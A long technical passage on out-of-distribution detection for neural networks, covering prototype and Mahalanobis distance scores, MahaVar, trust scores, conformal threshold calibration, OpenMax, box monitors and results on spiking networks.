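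$$K(\mu_k, h) = \frac{p_k - 1/C}{\sqrt{1 - 1/C}\,\sqrt{\|p\|_2^2 - 1/C}}\;\cos(\mu_k, h),$$

where $p$ is the vector of softmax probabilities for the new input. (The published formula lacks the square roots, but this doesn't affect the argument.) With ten classes, the fraction equals 1 if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, and 0.67 if two classes have a probability of 50% each. CTM drops the fraction and keeps the cosine. Since the derivation considers only the predicted class, it supports a predicted-class version of CTM at least as well as the published one, which searches all classes.

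In the original experiments, CTM had an average FPR95 of 18.2% on CIFAR-10 and 41.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 31.4% and 55.4% for a Mahalanobis detector. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, its average FPR95 was about 38.9%, compared with 54.3% for a nearest-neighbour detector. The OOD datasets were mostly scenery, textures and house numbers. None of the CIFAR tests used the other CIFAR dataset as near OOD, so they provide little evidence of how well CTM detects OOD inputs that closely resemble the training classes.

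### The trust score

Some scores compare the predicted class with the alternatives instead of choosing between the two rules. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. It measures how far the classifier agrees with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. With prototypes in place of training examples, it is the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class:

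$$T(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y}\,\min_{q \in P_c} d\big(h(x), q\big)}{\min_{q \in P_{\hat y}} d\big(h(x), q\big)}.$$

A trust score below 1 means the input lies closer to another class than to its predicted one. In the two-class example, the input at (3,5) scores 3/6, or 0.5, and the input at (5,3) scores 7/2, or 3.5. Jiang and colleagues report that the score consistently identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's confidence did.

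The trust score has a serious weakness as an OOD score, because a ratio of distances doesn't measure how far away the input is. An input at (20,0) gets the label A and lies 16 from A's prototype, far from anything in the training data. Its distance to B is 25, so its trust score is 1.56, well above 1. A's prototype is 9 from the nearest prototype of B, so by the triangle inequality an input labelled A at distance $d$ from A's prototype has a trust score of at most $1 + 9/d$. Very distant inputs therefore score at most slightly above 1, and a strict enough cut-off would reject them, but it would also reject ordinary inputs near the boundary between the classes. A designer who wants to detect both OOD inputs and misclassifications can compute the nearest-class distance and the trust score from the same set of distances.

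### MahaVar: the spread of the distances to all classes

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the distances to every class. Kim and Yoon sorted each input's Mahalanobis distances from the nearest class mean to the farthest. For in-distribution inputs, the first distance was much smaller than the rest, which were all similarly large. For out-of-distribution inputs, this gap was smaller. The variance of the distances across classes was therefore usually higher for in-distribution inputs.

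MahaVar adds this variance to Mahalanobis++, which scales the features to unit length and takes the distance to the nearest class mean. If $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$, the OOD score is

$$s(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big].$$

Suppose there are four classes, and two inputs have squared distances to them of (4, 10, 10, 10) and (4, 6, 6, 6). Their nearest distances are equal, so Mahalanobis++ can't separate them. The variances of the squared distances are 6.75 and 0.75. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores are 3.3 and 3.9, so the second input is more suspicious.

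Kim and Yoon explain the effect through neural collapse. Suppose that the features have unit length, that the class means sum to zero, and that the means all have length $R$ and form equal angles with each other. For simplicity, their analysis uses squared Euclidean distance, which is

$$\|h - \mu_c\|_2^2 = 1 + R^2 - 2\,h^\top\mu_c.$$

Only the last term differs between classes. Under these assumptions the variance works out as

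$$\operatorname{Var}_c\big[\|h-\mu_c\|_2^2\big] = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means.

This formula shows that the variance measures how much of the activation lies in directions that distinguish the classes, which is close to what the angle-based score in *ViM* measures. It doesn't measure closeness to any one class. With three classes and $R = 1$, an input at a class mean has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3. An input in the direction midway between two means, and as far from the centre as they are, has squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. Both sets have a variance of 2. The variance can therefore detect an OOD input that activates other directions, but detecting one that falls between two classes within the subspace requires the nearest distance.

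The experiments fit this account. On ImageNet, the variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9%, but adding it to the nearest distance improved the average results on all three training sets. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Trained on | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1%, 66.5% | 90.8%, 49.6% | 91.1%, 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9%, 90.7% | 82.8%, 70.3% | 83.8%, 68.0% |
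| ImageNet, average of three networks | 80.2%, 62.9% | 87.8%, 47.4% | 88.6%, 44.7% |

The gain over Mahalanobis++ is modest, and most of the improvement over the original Mahalanobis detector comes from scaling the features. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell most on iNaturalist's plant and animal pictures, from 22.2% to 16.1%, and rose slightly on textures, from 35.3% to 35.8%.

The number of features also matters. A thousand class means at equal angles to each other need at least 999 dimensions, and the vision transformer in the test had only 768 features. Its AUROC rose by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for each of the other two networks, which had more features than classes.

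The designer also has to choose $\alpha$. Kim and Yoon tuned it on validation data that included OOD images, and the best values for the three networks ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. On the ResNet-50, raising it to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A ratio version without $\alpha$ did about as well on that network, with an FPR95 of 40.0% against 41.3%. It is more attractive when there are no OOD images for tuning.

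The variance term also helps with distances other than Mahalanobis. On ImageNet it raised the AUROC from 86.7% to 87.5% with L1 distance and from 87.4% to 88.0% with Euclidean distance. A simple prototype detector could therefore add it without estimating a covariance matrix.

### Networks that predict no class

A language model has no class label for a whole request. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token in its vocabulary could be treated as a class, but the next token is weak evidence of what kind of text the model is reading, since a legal question and a recipe may both continue with "the".

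The developer can instead supply the classes, which might be domains such as medicine and law, tasks such as translation and summarisation, or harmful and harmless requests. The developer runs labelled examples through the model and records a hidden state for each, meaning the activation vector at a chosen layer. The model produces one such vector per token, so the developer also has to choose a position, such as the last token of the request, or average over all positions. The prototype for each class is the mean of its examples' vectors.

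The nearest-class rule works without further changes because it needs no prediction, whereas the predicted-class rule requires a separate classifier to assign each request to a group. Ren and colleagues used the nearest-class rule when they tested BERT on requests sorted by intent, since BERT had not learned to predict the intents.

With only two groups, it is easy to confuse classification with OOD detection. Let $\mu_0$ be the mean hidden state for harmless requests and $\mu_1$ the mean for harmful ones. A filter that checks which mean is closer uses the difference

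$$\|h-\mu_0\|_2^2 - \|h-\mu_1\|_2^2 = 2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top h + \|\mu_0\|_2^2 - \|\mu_1\|_2^2.$$

The squared length of $h$ cancels, so the filter is a linear classifier and ignores every direction perpendicular to the line between the means. If the harmless mean is (2,0) and the other mean is (6,0), a request at (2,9) gets the same difference, −16, as one at the harmless mean. The filter classifies both as clearly harmless, although the first is 9 away from any known request and the nearest-class distance would flag it.

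A small distance to the harmful mean, by contrast, indicates a familiar kind of harmful request, which an OOD detector should accept as in-distribution and a safety filter should block. A system that needs both functions should therefore use the nearest group and the distance to it as separate signals. A single mean is unlikely to represent harmless requests well because they vary so much. This group probably needs many prototypes, or a division into domains or tasks.

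## Setting the threshold

Designers usually set the threshold without OOD inputs. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes, they hold out some ID inputs as a calibration set, score them with the finished detector, and choose the threshold that accepts a target share of them. The target is usually 95%, which *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls standard evaluation practice.

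Martinez-Seras and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class. They take 1,000 training inputs per class that they did not use to build the prototypes, and choose as the threshold the distance that accepts the target share of those inputs. The detector then compares each new input's distance with the threshold for its predicted class.

### Calibration inputs that are new to the network

The network had already trained on those 1,000 inputs, even though they weren't used to compute the prototypes. Training adjusts the weights so that training inputs produce features typical of their classes, and new inputs of the same kind are usually a little farther from the prototypes. A threshold based on training inputs is therefore likely to be too tight.

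Suppose the distances average 10 with a standard deviation of 2 for training inputs, and 11 with a standard deviation of 2.5 for new ID inputs. If both are roughly Gaussian, a threshold of 13.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on the training inputs but 18% on the new ones. The gap may be small in the greyscale spiking networks, which trained for only five passes through the data. The colour network trained for 75 passes, so it had more opportunity to fit individual images.

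Mahalanobis distance has a further problem, because the covariance matrix also comes from the training features. The squared distances of the training inputs to their class means average exactly $D$, the number of features. For new inputs from the same Gaussian distributions, with $N$ training inputs spread evenly over $C$ classes, the average is about

$$D \cdot \frac{N + C}{N - C - D - 1}.$$

With 512 features and 25 training images from each of 100 classes, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from a new in-distribution input to its class prototype is 705. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training inputs would be about 560, so it would flag almost every new in-distribution input. With 500 images per class, the average falls to 519, and a threshold set the same way would flag about 8% of new in-distribution inputs.

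*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) requires calibration data that are independent of the training data. The simplest way to get them is to set inputs aside before training. If none were set aside, the designer can split the test set in two, calibrate on one half and evaluate the detector on the other.

### One threshold or one per class

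A single threshold treats classes unequally if some are more spread out than others. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and the distances from each class's inputs to its prototype are roughly Gaussian, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 for A, and mean 10 and standard deviation 2 for B.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| ID inputs flagged | Almost none | 10% |
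| Threshold per class | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| ID inputs flagged | 5% | 5% |

Both schemes accept 95% of ID inputs overall, but they flag different OOD inputs. If the network labels an OOD input A at a distance of 9, five standard deviations above that class's mean distance, the per-class threshold would flag it and the global threshold would accept it. Only the global threshold would flag an OOD input labelled B at a distance of 13.

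*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two schemes on microscope images of mouse liver. The ID classes were healthy tissue and several known kinds of lesion, and the OOD inputs were dying cells and processing artefacts. The score was the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class, with features scaled to unit length. With a global threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 28.1% of known-lesion pixels as OOD. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced this to 3.6% but raised the share of OOD pixels labelled as a known lesion from 0.7% to 10.5%.

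This comparison overstates the effect of per-class thresholds. Graf and colleagues chose the target share separately for each scheme, using 98.6% for the global threshold and 99.6% for the per-class ones, so part of both changes comes from a looser target. The extra errors also matter little to a pathologist who mainly wants to find abnormal tissue. The system labelled only 0.3% of OOD pixels as healthy with the global threshold and 0.1% with the per-class thresholds. For softmax and energy scores, per-class thresholds made little difference, presumably because those scores vary less from class to class.

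*Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) states that a single threshold is popular because it is easy to optimise. Per-class thresholds can be as easy to choose if one target share determines them all, but every class then needs enough calibration inputs. The designer should group these inputs by predicted label, as Graf and colleagues do, because only the predicted label is available when the detector scores a new input.

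Using a threshold $\tau_c$ for each class is the same as rescaling the scores and using one threshold for all, because

$$s(x) > \tau_{\hat y} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{s(x)}{\tau_{\hat y}} > 1.$$

An AUROC computed from raw distances therefore evaluates a different detector from the one that uses class thresholds. In the example, a class B input at a distance of 12 has a higher raw score than the OOD input labelled A at 9, so this pair lowers the AUROC. Dividing each distance by its class threshold gives 0.9 for the class B input and 1.6 for the OOD input, which ranks them correctly.

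Changing the target share moves each class's threshold along that class's own distribution of calibration scores. AUROC and FPR95 should therefore be computed from each input's percentile among the calibration scores of its predicted class. All inputs that score above their class's largest calibration score tie at the top percentile, so a small calibration set makes these measurements coarse.

### The conformal rule

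The share of calibration inputs below a threshold is only an estimate of the share of future ID inputs below it. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's scores into statistical guarantees, corrects for this. Let $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ be the sorted scores of $n$ calibration inputs, and let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate the designer will tolerate. The threshold is

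$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) uses the rule in this one-sided form, since only unusually high scores are suspicious.

The rule assumes that the calibration inputs and a future ID input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, as *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains. It is at most $s_{(k)}$ with probability $k/(n+1)$, which lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. This probability does not depend on the network, the distance or the shape of the score distribution.

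The table compares the rule with the ordinary 95th percentile, which takes the score at rank $0.95n$, rounded up.

| Calibration inputs | Ordinary rank | Average acceptance | Conformal rank | Average acceptance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 94.1% | 49 | 96.1% | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 190 | 94.5% | 191 | 95.0% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 950 | 94.9% | 951 | 95.0% | 0.7 points |

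The correction makes little difference with 1,000 inputs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the ordinary quantile and so describes its error level as approximate. With 19 inputs, the conformal threshold is the largest score. With fewer than 19, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so no finite threshold keeps the guarantee.

L1 distances between spike counts are whole numbers if the prototype's medians are, so several calibration inputs may tie at the threshold. The detector still accepts at least 95% of ID inputs on average, but it may accept noticeably more.

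The last column of the table shows how much the true acceptance rate varies between calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, whereas a designer normally has just one. If the scores have no ties, the true acceptance rate follows a $\text{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution. With 50 calibration inputs, a designer could easily get a true rate of 92%.

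Novello and colleagues checked this with about 530,000 spare house-number images. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, aimed for a 10% false-alarm rate with each, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

A designer who wants more certainty can set the threshold at a higher-ranked score. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an existing algorithm that picks the rank so that the error stays below a chosen level with high probability. To be at least 90% sure of accepting 95% of ID inputs, the designer needs the 960th of 1,000 scores instead of the 951st. With only 50 scores, the designer needs the largest one.

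This uncertainty matters more when each class has its own threshold. With 1,000 classes and 50 calibration images per class, the designer needs 50,000 images, and each class's true acceptance rate still has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A class with fewer than 19 images has too few to set its own threshold at a 95% target, so the designer has to pool it with similar classes.

### What conformal methods add to OOD detection

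The same ranks give each new input a p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Flagging inputs with a p-value of at most 0.05 is equivalent to using the conformal threshold. A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of ID inputs would score at least as high. This differs from the probability that the input is ID, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

If the detector processes inputs in batches, the designer can control the share of alarms that are false, which a 95% threshold leaves very high when OOD inputs are rare. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which

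$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{jq}{m},$$

and flags the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, on average, at most a share $q$ of the alarms are then false, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

However, no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 10,000 and $q = 10\%$, the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. If only 100 inputs in the batch are OOD, it would probably have to detect all of them to detect any, so it needs a much larger calibration set. For such batches, *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) uses weights to vary the cut-off between inputs, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives simultaneous bounds on the share of false alarms.

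Conformal methods can also correct benchmark results. Novello and colleagues recalculated AUROCs from the OpenOOD benchmark to be 99% sure of not underestimating the false-alarm rate. Most fell by one to two points. With near-OOD inputs, a nearest-neighbour detector went from 90.7% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10, and the plain Mahalanobis detector went from 58.8% to 56.9% on CIFAR-100. Published methods often differ by less than a point, but a lead that small can still be meaningful. Two detectors tested on the same images share much of the random error, so their difference is usually more certain than either score.

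Calibrating the threshold does not make a weak score better at finding OOD inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that controlling false alarms often reduces detection power. If OOD inputs have the same distribution of distances as ID inputs, a detector calibrated to accept exactly 95% of ID inputs will catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

The guarantee also fails if the calibration set isn't representative. This often happens with video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A thousand frames from 20 drives may carry little more information about new drives than 20 independent images would. The designer should collect many short recordings and keep each one entirely in either the training set or the calibration set.

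*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that OOD inputs left in the calibration set often make the test too lenient, because they tend to have high scores. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are OOD and have the 30 highest scores. A threshold at the 951st-lowest score then accepts about 98% of ID inputs instead of 95%, and the detector misses OOD inputs that the correct threshold would catch. With 50 such inputs, the threshold would be an OOD input's score.

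### Chi-square cut-offs

A designer can also derive a threshold from an assumed distribution of distances. If the features are Gaussian, squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. Nitsch and colleagues use this distribution to convert the distance to the predicted class into a confidence between 0 and 1. Their features are logits, so their system for recognising four kinds of road user has four degrees of freedom, and the 95% cut-off for the squared distance is 9.5. The cut-off rises to 18.3 for ten classes and to about 566 for 512 penultimate-layer features.

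A cut-off derived from a Gaussian model requires no calibration set, even for very low false-alarm rates. A conformal threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would need at least 9,999 calibration inputs. But the Gaussian cut-off's accuracy depends on the Gaussian assumption holding in the tail, where it is hardest to check, and real features often have heavy tails.

Small errors matter more as the number of features grows. If the true variance in every direction is 10% higher than the estimate, the 95% cut-off flags about 7% of ID inputs instead of 5% with four features, and about 46% with 512. With 512 features, the average squared distance rises from 512 to 563, just below the cut-off. A chi-square cut-off is therefore reasonable for a handful of well-behaved features, but in a wide layer it is at most a starting value to check against held-out inputs.

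### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2015 in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, assumes a distribution only for the largest distances. For each class, it averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training inputs to get a mean activation vector, measures those inputs' distances from it, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, for example the top 20. Extreme-value theory justifies this choice because the largest of many random values tend to follow one of a few families of distributions, including the Weibull, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution.

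In its simplest form, the fitted distribution is

$$F_c(d) = 1 - \exp\!\big(-(d/\lambda_c)^{\kappa_c}\big),$$

where $\lambda_c$ sets the scale of the distances for class $c$ and $\kappa_c$ sets how sharply the curve rises. For a new input, OpenMax reduces the logits of the highest-scoring classes by a share that grows with $F_c(d)$, and gives the amount it removes to an extra "unknown" class. It then applies softmax to all the classes, including the unknown one. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

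In the earlier network, the cat logit is 8 and the dog logit is 1. Suppose OpenMax adjusts only the cat logit. If the input is at a distance where $F = 0.2$, the cat logit falls to 6.4 and the unknown class gets a logit of 1.6, which gives it a probability of less than 1%. If $F = 0.75$, the cat logit falls to 2 and the unknown class gets a logit of 6, which gives it a probability of 98%.

OpenMax fits its distributions to training inputs, so it too can flag ordinary new inputs as unusual. The designer must also choose how many distances count as the tail and how many logits to adjust. Its benefit over simpler scores is doubtful. In Novello and colleagues' uncorrected results, OpenMax had lower AUROCs on near OOD than maximum softmax probability for all three training sets, including 76.7% against 80.4% on CIFAR-100. On far OOD for CIFAR-100, its AUROC was slightly higher, at 79.1% against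 77.6%.

### Box monitors

A box monitor replaces the distance threshold with a separate range for every unit. For each predicted class, it stores the lowest and highest activation of each unit in training, and raises an alarm if any unit's activation falls outside its range. The best-known version is *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2020). *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) describes it as comparing new features with the smallest boxes that contain the training features.

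A class can have several boxes, one for each cluster, for the same reason it can have several prototypes. A single box around class B's two crosses in the earlier example contains the empty point (3,8), while two separate boxes exclude it. Boxes also ignore correlations between units. If two units normally rise and fall together, an input with one unit high and the other low still passes when each is within its own range.

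Checking many units separately can produce many false alarms. If a box spans the activations of 1,000 inputs and a new ID input is exchangeable with them, the chance that any given unit falls outside its range is 2 in 1,001. With 512 independent units, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is 64%. The actual rate should be lower because real units are correlated and a ReLU unit whose recorded minimum is zero cannot fall below it. The designer will still usually need to enlarge the boxes.

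The conformal rule can determine by how much. If the box for the predicted class has its centre at $m_j$ and half-width $r_j$ in unit $j$, the score

$$s(x) = \max_j \frac{|h_j - m_j|}{r_j}$$

is the factor by which the box would have to grow to include the input. The original monitor accepts scores up to 1, and a calibrated one accepts scores up to $\tau$. In this form, a box monitor is a prototype detector that scales each unit by its range and considers only the largest deviation. It is good at catching a single extreme unit and poor at catching small deviations in many.

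In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023) compared boxes with their own distance monitor, which also has one threshold per class. For each class, they store the tenth of the correctly classified training vectors that lie in the densest regions. They measure the distances among these stored vectors and from them to the misclassified training vectors of the same class. The threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in the range where the two sets of distances overlap. A new input triggers an alarm if its average distance to the stored vectors exceeds the threshold.

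Ferreira and colleagues ran 16 tests with unfamiliar classes. They scored each method by the Matthews correlation coefficient between its alarms and the network's wrong predictions, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. The box monitor and SENA shared the best average rank. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD, SENA scored 0.60, the boxes 0.48 and maximum softmax probability 0.33. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the boxes scored 0.41, SENA 0.38 and maximum softmax probability 0.27. The output-based scores may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose thresholds by how well each score detected errors on the training set, where a network makes few.

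### Why known OOD inputs can mislead

Choosing the threshold that best separates ID inputs from a collected set of OOD inputs works if future OOD inputs resemble the collected ones, but it can miss OOD inputs that lie closer to the prototypes. Suppose ID distances average 10, those of the collected OOD inputs average 24, and both have a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 17 separates them almost perfectly. But it would catch only 7% of near-OOD inputs whose distances average 14 with the same standard deviation, while the ordinary 95% threshold of 13.3 would catch 64%.

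Dang and colleagues tested this with 24 monitors, including ones based on Mahalanobis distance and on boxes. They tested each one on nine problems, such as new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. The monitors were meant to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input was OOD. The researchers tuned the threshold on ID data alone, or on ID data plus examples of the problem under test, of the other eight problems, or of all nine.

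Tuning the threshold on ID data and the right problem worked best. Adding the other eight problems made the results worse, and with those eight included, it made no significant difference whether the right problem was there too. When the designer doesn't know which problem to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ID data alone and maximising the geometric mean of the share of wrong predictions rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted. This method scored higher on that mean than tuning with unrelated problems added, and about the same on F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. It also did better than a fixed 95% acceptance rate on both measures.

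These results transfer only partly to OOD detection. Dang and colleagues could tune on ID data alone because it includes wrong predictions, which served as examples to reject. ID data contains no examples that an OOD detector should reject, so the designer has to set a target acceptance rate instead. Known OOD inputs are still useful for checking the finished detector, preferably in several sets of varying difficulty.

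### Choosing the target rate

There is nothing special about 95%. The right target depends on what each error costs and how common OOD inputs are. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the cost of a miss. The average cost per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,c_F\,P(s > \tau \mid \text{ID}) + \pi\,c_M\,P(s \le \tau \mid \text{OOD}).$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. Raising the acceptance rate for in-distribution inputs from 95% to 99% avoids 396 false alarms. If the detector then misses 25 more OOD inputs, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. But the designer rarely knows how many more OOD inputs the detector will miss, because that depends on inputs that haven't appeared yet.

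A limit on false alarms is easier to set. If the system processes 10,000 inputs a day and staff can review 100 alarms, the false-alarm rate has to be below 1%. A lower target rate requires more calibration data for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues show that the relative variation in the true false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs and $\alpha$ is the target rate. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the true rate typically differs from its target by about 14% of the target when the target is 5%, and by about 32% when it is 1%. Reducing the difference to 14% at the 1% target would take 5,000 inputs.

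Graf and colleagues instead set the threshold by limiting the error they most wanted to avoid, which was mistaking abnormal tissue for healthy tissue. They tried target shares from 95% to almost 100% and chose the one with the fewest false alarms among those that kept this error to at most 0.25% of abnormal tissue. Stricter limits produced too many false alarms on whole slides. The validation images contained no OOD tissue, so the limit covered only known lesions. The final system also met the limit on the test images, where it mistook 0.16% of abnormal tissue, including OOD tissue, for healthy tissue, but the procedure did not guarantee this.

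### When to recalibrate

Any change to the network's weights changes its activations, so the designer should rebuild the prototypes and then reset the threshold after retraining or fine-tuning. The same applies to changes in how the network processes inputs. For example, running a spiking network for 64 time steps instead of 50 would raise its spike counts by roughly 28%, which would change the distances. Adding or removing prototypes also requires a new threshold, even if the network stays the same.

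The ID inputs can change too. Graf and colleagues found different false-alarm rates on validation and test images, and they attribute the difference to varying amounts of glycogen, a stored sugar, in healthy liver cells. In a separate drug study, the detector flagged parts of a healthy sample as OOD because the cells contained little glycogen. They don't consider this an error, since most of the training tissue looked different. A laboratory that regularly receives such samples would probably want to recalibrate.

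The alarm rate can reveal a change in the inputs. Suppose a detector with a 5% target and 1,000 calibration inputs processes 1,000 independent ID inputs a day. It should raise about 50 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. The calibration set and daily chance each contribute half of the variance. A day with 80 alarms would be unusual. The count alone doesn't show whether ID inputs have changed or OOD inputs have arrived, so someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged inputs.

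Recalibrating automatically on all recent inputs is risky when alarms have increased. If new OOD inputs caused the extra alarms, they will enter the calibration set and raise the threshold until the detector accepts many of them. The new calibration set should contain only inputs that a person or another reliable check has confirmed as ID. It should include confirmed inputs that the detector flagged, because leaving them out would make the new threshold too low.

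Sometimes a new threshold isn't enough. If a camera starts operating at night and the average distance from familiar objects to their class prototypes rises from 10 to 14, a threshold high enough for night images will miss many OOD inputs by day. Separate thresholds for day and night would avoid this. Adding prototypes built from night images may work better, because it can reduce the distances for familiar objects at night.

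## Results of the prototype detector on spiking networks

Martinez-Seras and colleagues tested the complete spike-count detector, with median prototypes, L1 distance and the predicted-class rule, on 74 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. It had the highest AUROC in 44 of them and tied for the highest in one. In some of the others, its AUROC was far below the highest.

### Spiking units, networks and baselines

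A spiking unit has an internal voltage that rises as spikes arrive from earlier units and leaks away over time. When the voltage passes a threshold, the unit emits a spike and the voltage drops back to zero. In a simplified version, the voltage at time step $t$ is

$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + I_t,$$

where $I_t$ is the weighted sum of the incoming spikes and $\beta$ is the share of the voltage that survives from one step to the next.

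Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the threshold is 1. A steady input of 0.6 takes the voltage to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, so the unit spikes every third step and has a spike count of 16 after 50 steps. A steady input of 1.2 makes it spike at every step, for a count of 50. A steady input of 0.4 never raises the voltage above 0.8, so the count is zero.

The output units accumulate voltage without firing. Each unit's highest voltage during the run serves as the logit for its class, so output-based detectors work on these networks too.

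The main greyscale tests used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 200 units and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 300 units. The tests on colour images used a network with three convolutional layers followed by layers of 2,048 and 100 units.

Each greyscale network was trained on one of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), KMNIST (Japanese characters) or EMNIST Letters (handwritten Latin letters). Its OOD inputs came from the other three datasets and from notMNIST (letters in printed fonts), Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets) and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. This gives 24 pairs of training and OOD datasets for each architecture.

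The baselines were maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the energy score. The researchers left out ODIN's pixel step, partly because it needs gradients that a fully spiking network can only approximate. For every pair, they tried several temperatures for ODIN and reported the best result. This favours ODIN, because a designer would need the OOD test images to choose the temperature this way. In 14 of the 24 fully connected tests, ODIN's AUROC was identical to that of maximum softmax probability, presumably because the best temperature was 1, which makes the two scores the same.

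Martinez-Seras and colleagues did not test a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour baseline. All their baselines use only the logits or the probabilities, so outperforming them shows that the spike counts contain useful information that the output lacks, but not that prototypes and L1 distance are the best way to use it.

### Greyscale images

With the fully connected networks, the prototype detector had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 24 pairs. Its average AUROC was 86.5%, against 79.4% for ODIN, and its average FPR95 was 42.5%, against 61.3%. With the convolutional networks, it had the highest AUROC in 16 pairs and averaged 86.7%, against 82.2% for ODIN.

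Results for individual pairs varied enormously. The table gives AUROCs (in per cent) for some of the best and worst.

| Network | Trained on | OOD inputs | Prototype | Softmax | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | notMNIST | 99.29 | 64.42 | 64.42 | 20.67 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 | 99.60 | 80.13 | 80.13 | 16.92 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | Omniglot | 72.91 | 93.61 | 95.89 | 95.80 |
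| Fully connected | KMNIST | Omniglot | 54.15 | 94.43 | 96.66 | 96.38 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 97.45 | 49.83 | 65.76 | 82.50 |
| Convolutional | KMNIST | Omniglot | 92.93 | 84.43 | 87.78 | 87.35 |
| Convolutional | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 60.07 | 74.17 | 76.94 | 73.53 |
| Convolutional | KMNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 | 47.35 | 85.66 | 92.24 | 85.36 |

In the last row, the detector did slightly worse than guessing. On average, its out-of-distribution scores were no higher for photographs of animals and vehicles than for the Japanese characters the network was trained on.

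An energy AUROC of 20.67% means that the notMNIST letters usually produced larger logits than the digits did. The letter images were probably brighter and made many units spike, which would increase both the logits and the distance from every prototype. Omniglot characters produced small logits, which suggests that they activated the fully connected networks only weakly.

L1 distance can be much larger for an image that produces many spikes than for one that produces none. Suppose a prototype has spike counts of (20, 10, 0, 0). A bright image with counts of (45, 40, 35, 30) is at a distance of 120 from it. An image that produces no spikes is at a distance of only 30, the sum of the prototype's counts. An ordinary but slightly unusual digit with counts of (10, 18, 8, 6) is at a distance of 32, so the detector gives it a higher out-of-distribution score than the silent image.

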